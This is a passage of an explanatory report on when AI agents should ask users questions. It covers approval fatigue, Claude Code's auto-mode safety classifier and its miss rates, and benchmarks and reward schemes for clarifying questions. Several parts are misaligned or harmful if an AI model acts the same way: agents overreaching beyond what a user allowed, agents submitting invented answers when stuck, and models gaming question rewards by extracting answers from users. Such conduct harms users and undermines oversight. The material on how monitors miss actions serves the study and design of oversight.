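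For inputs on the short tasks, an answer after the halfway point was worse than none, but the paper's summary is too strong in stating this as a general rule. On code repair, even an answer 90% of the way through was better than never getting one. On a third set, simulated office work, the models failed so often that timing made little visible difference. Each figure in the table rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

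The researchers explain the decline with a limit on what an answer can be worth:

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing information. If an answer was worth 8 minutes at the start and three quarters of the work so far depended on it, the answer is now worth at most 2 minutes. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work, so an answer about file names, which can be changed later, can keep more of its value than the formula allows.

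When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of office work, where the prompt warned that information might be missing, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask sooner.

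### Batching questions and working while they wait

If each interruption takes $\kappa$ minutes of a person's time and each answer takes $\eta$ minutes, then $n$ questions take $n(\kappa + \eta)$ minutes when asked separately and $\kappa + n\eta$ minutes when asked in one message. Suppose a single question takes 2 minutes, with 1.5 spent getting back to other work and 0.5 spent answering. Three questions then take 6 minutes separately and 3 minutes together.

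Batching questions has limits. An agent may hold back a question about the goal until the answer has lost most of its value. Some questions also depend on the answers to others. For example, an agent doesn't need to ask where to archive the drafts if the user wants them deleted. Users will also tolerate only a limited number of questions. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, count up to three questions as clarification and more than three as interrogation. An agent should therefore ask early about the goal, include any other independent questions that are worth answering, and turn the rest into stated assumptions.

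An agent can usually keep working while it waits for an answer, as long as it avoids anything the answer could change. In *Nexus*, an agent can look up past records while it waits for confirmation, but it can't take the action that needs consent. The agent in *Research-Native by Construction* saves its work before it asks, so that the user's answer can't refer to something that doesn't exist yet.

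An agent that finds the answer while it waits should withdraw the question. Wang and colleagues show that being able to do so can make it sensible to ask sooner. In one of their examples, an agent that can't withdraw a question does best to search the records first, at an average total cost of 3.60, while one that can does best to ask immediately, at 3.55. The difference is tiny, and the task finishes sooner partly because the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

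### Four messages about the shared folder

Suppose that seven of the twelve old drafts belong to the user and five to colleagues, and that the agent has no archive or recycle bin. It could send any of these messages:

- Poor question: "How would you like the folder organised, and can I clean up the old files?"
- Good question: "May I permanently delete your seven old drafts? If I do, the client will see only the current proposal on Monday, but nobody will be able to get the drafts back. If I don't, the client might open one with an old price. I'll keep them unless you reply 'delete'. I won't touch your colleagues' drafts."
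- Option list: "Which names do you prefer? A: '2026-11-30 proposal', '2026-12-02 price list'. B: 'price list 2026-12-02', 'proposal 2026-11-30'. I suggest A, because most of the files already start with a date. You can also reply 'no preference'."
- Stated assumption: "I put the date first in the file names, because most of them already had one. Reply 'topic' and I'll switch them."

The poor question covers two decisions. To answer the first half, the user has to design a filing system from scratch. A user who answers "yes" to the second half might expect the agent to move the old files somewhere tidy.

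If the names were the only doubt, the earlier figures wouldn't justify an interruption, and the agent should rename the files and send the stated assumption. But the drafts are worth interrupting the user about, and once the user is reading that message, looking at two short lists might take another half a minute. The agent should send the good question and the option list together, before it renames anything. While it waits, it can work out which version of each document is current. If the user hasn't replied by the time the names have to be ready for Monday's meeting, the agent should put the date first, tell the user it has done so, and leave every draft where it is.

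## What too many questions cost in deployed agents

A single message about the drafts and the file names takes a minute or two of the user's time. If the software required approval for every change, the same job would produce about forty requests to rename a file, then seven to delete a draft. By the time the deletions came up, the user would probably be clicking "approve" without reading. This decline in attention as requests multiply is called approval fatigue. Much of the evidence about it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software.

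### Permission prompts and the model's own questions

Claude Code can stop because a product rule requires approval or because the model decides it needs clarification. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, lists the two separately. Before Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, the product asked permission to run shell commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started. (Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including erasing a project.) These prompts appeared even when the model had no doubt about what the user wanted.

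A developer can remove permission prompts by changing a rule, but has to improve the model's judgement to reduce its unnecessary questions. Evidence about either one is weak evidence about the other, because people who approve every shell command without reading it may still think hard about a well-chosen question.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Developers may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, and Anthropic has separately put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

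A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were fine. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported a rate of 93%, so the refusal rate has more than halved. People may be paying less attention, or Claude may be proposing fewer bad commands.

The two rates do show how much an answer can tell the agent. If a share $p$ of users approve, the entropy of the answer is

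$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information when answers divide 97/3, and at most 0.96 bits when they divide 61/39, as they do for plans. An answer about a plan can therefore carry about five times as much information. If people approve without reading, their answers carry less information about what they want.

Part of the difference may be that a plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough to reject it. If a plan contains 16 independent decisions and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each (the refusal rate for permission prompts), the chance of at least one objection is $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or 39%. People may therefore be no pickier about plans than about commands. Even so, a plan lets them raise all their objections at once, before the agent does work it would have to redo.

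Information also isn't the same as value. The table adds invented reading times to Anthropic's figures.

| | Permission prompt | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per 100 | 3 | 39 |
| Information per answer | 0.19 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Time to read one (invented) | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Reading time per refusal | 5.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |

At these reading times, permission prompts save time overall if the average refusal saves more than 5.6 minutes. One refusal that saves a day's work would make up for the time spent reading about 2,900 prompts. A prompt that almost everybody approves can therefore be worth showing, as with the drafts that only 5% of users would have wanted to keep. But this holds only if people notice the command they should refuse.

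### A planted dangerous command

To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study and approved or refused commands as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because the command never ran.

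The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each caught something that the other missed, which gives the full set of outcomes:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
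| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed. Adding an ordinary permission prompt, so that a command needed approval from both, would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Some of this decline may be because people who approve quickly get through more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50.

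Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and its damage would take eight hours to repair. Running every command without a prompt then loses an average of 28.8 seconds per command. Each prompt saves an average of 25.9 of those seconds if the user catches 90% of the dangerous commands, 4.9 if the user catches 17%, and 1.4 if the user catches 5%. If a prompt takes 5 seconds to answer, it is well worth having for the careful user who catches 90%, about breaks even early in an ordinary session, when the user catches 17%, and wastes time later on, when the rate falls to 5%.

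An unnecessary prompt therefore takes up the user's time and also makes them less likely to catch a dangerous command later. A calculation that treats each question separately leaves out this second effect. In the shared folder, asking about the forty harmless renames would use up attention that the user needs for the seven deletions.

The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The dangerous commands were obvious, and both people and the check might do worse on subtle ones. Anthropic, which commissioned the study, also sells the product that the results favour. These problems make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch mistakes in their own work, but the gap of 75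 percentage points could shrink a lot and still be large.

### How users avoid the prompts

Many users had already found ways to stop the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Some rules were narrow, but 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files just as easily. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

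In addition, 62% of users had at some time switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with every prompt off. Excessive prompting can therefore leave users with no protection. Designers of a product that asks about everything should expect many users to turn all the prompts off, and should judge the design by that outcome rather than assume that users read every prompt.

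### The change to auto mode

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On October 22, it said it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps the following week. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review.

In the version that Anthropic described when it introduced auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

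1. Claude Code lets Claude read files, search them, and edit files inside the project folder without any check, because the user can review and reverse those edits.
2. A second model looks at every other action and quickly decides whether it might be dangerous. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If this filter objects, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
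4. If it still objects, Claude learns why and looks for a safer method, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and involves the user.

The checking model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't argue it into approving something. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its own employees' agents:

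| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 actions) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 85 per 1,000 harmless actions to 4, but it also lets more overreaching actions through. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, since Claude can often find another way without involving the user.

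The 17% rests on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases were real attempts by an agent to do more than its user wanted, and Anthropic collected some of them because an employee had refused them. The check would therefore have let through some actions that an attentive person stopped. Anthropic has since changed the check, so its current rate may be different.

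In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The same ambiguity about permission divided the annotators in DelegationBench. Anthropic wrote that it had found no change to the check's instructions that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

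Anthropic also wrote that auto mode is a big improvement for people who would otherwise turn off every prompt, but arguably a step backwards for people who read each prompt carefully. The planted commands suggest that few people read prompts that carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

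This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use Claude Code. One engineer, Chad Kunsman at the payroll company Gusto, switches to checking each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe accidents simply because people use them for more dangerous work.

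The percentages also apply only to sessions that the safety systems flagged, so without the flagging rates they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, 10,000 sessions of each kind would include about 6 severe accidents with manual approval and 7 with auto mode, which reverses the ranking. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones could just as well make auto mode look better.

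With auto mode, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic also reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. That figure may partly reflect which customers chose to adopt auto mode, and it doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

### When Claude stops by itself

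Auto mode removes prompts that come from the product's rules, so more of the remaining interruptions come from the model. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined 500,000 occasions when Claude Code finished a stretch of work and handed control back to the user, and 500,000 when the user interrupted it. Claude itself classified the reasons. These were the most common ones for stopping:

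| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude stopped most often to present options, nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify the request. Only about one stop in nine was to ask permission. Claude might have avoided some of the stops for diagnostic information by running the test itself, but others would have needed something that only the user could see.

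Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its uncertainty. But Anthropic also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. It adds that features such as plan mode, in which Claude writes a plan before changing anything, may affect how often Claude stops.

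If an agent asks more questions on complex tasks, that is weak evidence of good judgement. Complex tasks contain more decisions, so an agent that asked about one decision in ten at random would also ask more on them. To find out whether the questions were well timed, someone would have to compare the results with and without the answers.

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude also asked too little. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude might have got some of this information sooner by asking. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% came because the user had changed the requirements.

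Less involvement didn't necessarily produce worse work. From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved during this period, so the fall in interventions may not have caused the better results. All of these data predate the change to auto mode and mostly cover programming.

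### Time spent waiting for people

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concluded that human attention now limits how much the agents can produce. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the study found that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

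That 80% includes time when an agent has finished its task and needs a new one, or when its user is in a meeting, so it doesn't measure over-asking. An idle agent isn't necessarily a waste, either. If a person runs five agents and each is busy a fifth of the time, one agent is working at any moment on average, which may be as much as that person can supervise. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

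The more important problems are that questions delay the task and each agent takes up its user's attention. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results as 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineers and researchers. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer can't read it all, and a question halfway down a long report may go unnoticed.

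The agents also do a poor job of showing which requests are urgent. One engineer in the study compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as anxiously as they would with a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks the agents can't judge when to interrupt because they don't know what the engineer is trying to do at that moment. An agent could partly make up for this by giving a deadline along with its default. People could then leave "I'll keep the drafts unless you reply" until the afternoon and respond right away to "the client's link goes live in ten minutes."

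Some Anthropic employees have built an agent to sort the requests from their other agents. Managing agents, which includes planning for them and monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that a program estimated these shares from a sample of 2,000 one-line descriptions of chats. It also notes that outsiders can't check the results, since Anthropic hasn't released the data, and that the company tripled in size within a year. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace because it builds agents and urges its staff to use them, and most users elsewhere have far fewer agents competing for their attention.

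### Whether fewer prompts remove useful checks

Evidence from other companies is mostly anecdotal. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a tool that had a small model approve routine actions, about 90% of them all, and sent sensitive ones to a person. At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck collected these accounts for Anthropic's website, so they come from satisfied customers. Zheng and colleagues' experiment, independent of Anthropic, also found that people checked less carefully, but after clarifying questions rather than permission prompts.

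One objection to removing permission prompts is that people refused 3% of them, or 30 in every 1,000. Some of the refused commands were presumably dangerous, and the automatic check would block most of the obviously dangerous ones. But people also refuse harmless commands that aren't what they want. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would let an agent rename forty files by topic for a user who wanted them named by date. Without prompts, the user would find out afterwards unless the model decided to ask, so removing prompts makes it more important that the model asks good questions.

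Users can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns in which users interrupted Claude also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead correct the agent as it works. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because that would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

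This kind of correction works better for software, where a user can restore an earlier version, than for permanent deletions or sent emails. The engineers Vorwerck interviewed make roughly the same distinction. Kunsman approves changes to live systems by hand, Zhou reads every comment Claude writes on a colleague's code before it goes out, and Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

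Asking only about irreversible actions would produce few prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents that other companies had built on Claude. The estimate relies on Claude's reading of each action, and some actions may have been tests, but it suggests that a product could keep a human check on irreversible actions and drop most other checks.

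Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough, however. Even early in a session, before they had much time to tire, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. When a prompt shows only a line of code, the user has to work out what the code would do. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people respond more critically when they can see what the agent intends and how it would affect their work, although nobody has tested plans with a planted mistake in the same way.

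## Training and testing an agent to ask at the right rate

How readily a model asks questions depends largely on its training. Suppose a labeler compares two responses to "tidy the project folder". One lists forty new file names, and the other asks, "Do you look for these files by date or by topic?" The list looks finished. The question may lead to a better folder, but the labeler has to judge it before anyone answers.

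### Why a question loses to an answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. The way developers collect preferences fits their explanation. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five annotators compared responses, but only for the last turn of a conversation. The developers kept the three annotations that agreed most and excluded a pair from reward-model training if even those three differed by more than two points. A reward model built from such data is trained on few of the requests that divide people most, and asking a question may be most useful for some of those requests.

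Language models that act as judges also favour answers over clarifying questions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues had a judge score responses to underspecified requests. Those that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. This gap alone doesn't prove bias, because a short reply that covers several readings may well serve the user better than a question. But the judge scored each question without seeing what it led to, so a question that would have produced a perfect result got no credit for it.

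The researchers also checked how WildBench's automated judge had treated the eight underspecified requests among their 50 most divisive. At least one model had asked for clarification in six of these, and the clarifying reply lost in five of the six. The sample is tiny, and a judge choosing at random would have about an 11% chance of rejecting at least five of the six, but the result is consistent with the scores. A developer who uses such a judge to choose between models, or to supply the reward in training, will probably end up with a model that asks less.

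### Rating the conversation after the answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed what the labels measure. Their method works like this:

1. They take a factual question for which different annotators gave different answers, and treat each answer as what one user expected.
2. A model proposes some clarifying questions and some direct answers.
3. A simulated version of each user replies to each clarifying question, and the model then gives that user a final answer.
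4. The response that leads to the expected answer for the most users wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

After training on these labels, three small models gave answers that matched what users expected 4% to 5% better than after training on ordinary labels. A version that could also answer directly was 3% more accurate in deciding whether to ask.

This method comes close to using disagreement among people as a training signal. If everybody expects the same answer, asking and answering directly satisfy the same number of people, and the tie goes to the direct answer. If one user in five expects something else, a good question satisfies all five and the direct answer only four, so the model learns to ask. However, the method considers the effort of answering a question only when there is a tie. If 60% of people want the date first in file names, a good question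 would win easily, even though by the earlier figures it would save 1.2 minutes and take up 2. Subtracting a penalty for each question would correct this.

A model could also game the labels by getting the user to give away the answer. In their evaluation, Zhang, Knox and Choi counted a simulated reply as a failure if it contained the expected answer.

### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

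In those experiments the ambiguity is in the request itself, but an agent often finds out what it doesn't know only after it has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks around such gaps, half of them software repairs and half database questions. Annotators at Scale AI took tasks that models could already do and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. In one, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but nothing defines "quick". In another, the request is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

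The agent can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

To check that the gaps emerge during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description and the ability to ask. It found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent therefore can't ask everything at the start, even though answers are less useful the later they come.

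The models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The table shows the two kinds of task separately.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
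| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| *Software* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The success rates are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 14% of the time in a single attempt.

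The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models asked one or two questions per task and rarely noticed that anything was missing. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude explored at length and sometimes recognised that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 8 of the 20 database failures where it was able to ask questions and had pursued the wrong goal or invented something. A language model sorted these failures into types, and some types contain few cases, so the descriptions are better evidence than the exact percentages.

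Those models are now old. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3 and GPT 6 Astra has 65.3. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, since the figures for the two GPT models in the table are close to those in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 in the ranking and 24 in the paper, so a change in the test may explain part of the rise. Even so, a model can't solve four in five of the benchmark's tasks unless it gets most of the missing information. The ranking doesn't show how many useless questions each model asked.

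Instructions can also change the result a lot. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested complete coding products rather than bare models. When they told Codex with GPT-5.5 that it must ask and would fail otherwise, its score rose from 7% to 53% and its questions per task from 0.5 to 4.7. With the best instructions they found, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 15%. It responded more to a rule that forbade it to infer an answer from existing code. In ordinary work, that rule would make agents ask about many things they could look up. It helps on HiL-Bench because every task there contains at least three gaps that only a person can fill.

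### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues also score the questions themselves, with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an agent asks 20 questions during a set of tasks with 30 gaps, and 12 of the questions are useful, each for a different gap. Its precision is 12/20 = 0.6, its recall is 12/30 = 0.4, and its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.48. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of 0.08, and its Ask-F1 is below 0.15.

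A single score can still leave out what matters to the user. In the first example, an agent that asked only 10 questions, all useful, would score 0.50 and beat the agent that scored 0.48, but it would leave 20 gaps open instead of 18. Ask-F1 also gives every gap the same weight, so a question about hyphens counts as much as one about deleting the only copy of a draft.

HiL-Bench also leaves out the cases where knowing other people's preferences would help an agent most. Each gap must have one correct resolution that the agent can't guess, and the annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. An agent therefore never gets credit for correctly assuming what most people would want.

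### Training on the same idea

Trinh and colleagues then used the idea behind Ask-F1 to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Because Ask-F1 produces only one number at the end of a long task, they broke it into smaller rewards. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

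The researchers trained a model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests the models learned something general about when to ask. With only 30 test tasks, though, a success rate can have a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

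The smaller rewards don't always rank agents as Ask-F1 would. For a task with four gaps:

| What the agent does | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Asks one question, which is relevant | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Asks 20 questions, 4 of them relevant | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Asks 4 questions, all relevant | 2.20 | 1.00 |

An agent that asks its user 20 questions earns a slightly higher reward than one that asks a single good question. In such a task, a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap, so training could produce a model that wastes most of its questions. The reward also gives no credit for finishing the task, so an agent could in principle ask four perfect questions, ignore the answers and get the full reward. Since every training task has gaps, the model gets no practice with tasks where it shouldn't ask anything.

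### CIGAsk: rewarding what the answer changes

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) proposes CIGAsk, a method that rewards a question according to how useful the reply turns out to be. In one example, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means and gives the right figure.

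To measure usefulness, the researchers keep a frozen copy of the model that training never changes. They compare the probability it gives to the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the user's reply $u$:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with } u) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without } u)$$

If "2019" raises the probability of the right figure from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the model receives 0.3 times that, or 0.42. It receives almost nothing for a reply that only repeats the request, because the probability barely changes. Freezing the copy keeps the model from grading its own questions as it changes. When the current model did the grading instead, it asked on only 23% of ambiguous requests and its answers got much worse.

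A model that never asks can't learn to ask from this reward, so Li, Wu and Meng add a bonus or penalty that depends on whether annotators marked the request as ambiguous. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking. It also receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the quality of its final answer.

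They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, with GPT-4o playing the user. The table shows the results on the financial tables, with answer quality scored from 0 to 1.

| Version | Answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarded for answer quality only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
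| Answer quality and usefulness | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer quality and ambiguity bonus | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk, with all three | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

The ambiguity bonus had the largest effect on getting the model to ask, and the usefulness reward made its questions better. Without the bonus, about twice as many questions failed, for example because the model asked something and then answered it itself. The finished model kept its accuracy on two sets of ordinary trivia questions, and stopped to ask on only 6% of one set and 9% of the other.

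Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so asking on 26% of the clear ones produces many unnecessary questions. In 1,000 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, which means roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The size of the bonus may be partly responsible. Asking raises it by 0.6 on an ambiguous request and lowers it by 0.3 on a clear one, so before the training procedure rescales the rewards, asking increases the expected bonus whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third.

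A model could game the usefulness reward by asking, "Which figure do you expect to see?" If the user knew the figure and supplied it, the reward would rise a lot. The model could also ask for a fact it could have looked up, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the user was the only source. The bonus is even easier to exploit, because any question earns it on an ambiguous request, and three questions earn as much as one. A penalty for taking up the user's time would discourage extra questions, and giving no credit for facts in the agent's own records would discourage it from asking for them.

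Both rewards also need information that a deployed agent doesn't have. The researchers had a correct answer for every question and a yes-or-no label for ambiguity. They suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's own answers vary, but a model's uncertainty has been a poor guide to disagreement among people. Survey data would be better. A developer could ask many people what they would want and how much a mistake would bother them, then reward each question by the value of its answer minus the trouble of asking it.

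### A test for predicted disagreement

As of December 2026, no published test appears to measure disagreement among many people and compare how often an agent asks at each level of it. The closest is DelegationBench, where Pochampally found that models ask less when they carry out a task than when they judge one. It has three annotators per scenario, so the measured share of annotators who would act can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

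In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present a good way to score whole conversations. An agent gets 1 point for identifying what the user meant, and the score subtracts a small amount for every token (roughly a word) the agent writes, plus penalties for useless questions. Regret is a reference planner's score on the same problem minus the agent's. But they treat every reading of a request as equally likely and remove requests where one reading clearly dominates, so their results can't cover a 95/5 split between readings.

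A test of the signal could work as follows:

1. Write about 120 cases that an agent could meet in real tasks, each with at least two possible actions.
2. Ask several hundred people what they would want in each case, with a box for "I don't mind", and how much time or trouble the wrong action would cause them. Put some of the cases to the same people again a week later.
3. Have the agent predict how people will divide, and score the prediction separately from what the agent does.
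4. Run each case several times as a real task with tools. Draw the user at random from the people surveyed, so that a user from a 5% minority turns up in about one run in twenty.
5. Work out from the survey whether a question was worth its cost, and compare that with whether the agent asked.

The second round of answers is meant to separate real disagreement from unstable opinions. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The large number of people matters most for measuring small minorities. A hundred people are enough to measure an even split to within about 10 percentage points, but several hundred are needed to reliably distinguish a 1% minority from a 5% one.

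The table shows what the agent should do if a question takes 2 minutes and either mistake wastes the time at the top of the column. The numbers in the cells are the value of the answer in minutes.

| How people divide | 3-minute mistake | 6-minute mistake | 60-minute mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 0.03, act | 0.06, act | 0.6, act |
| 95 to 5 | 0.15, act | 0.3, act | 3, ask |
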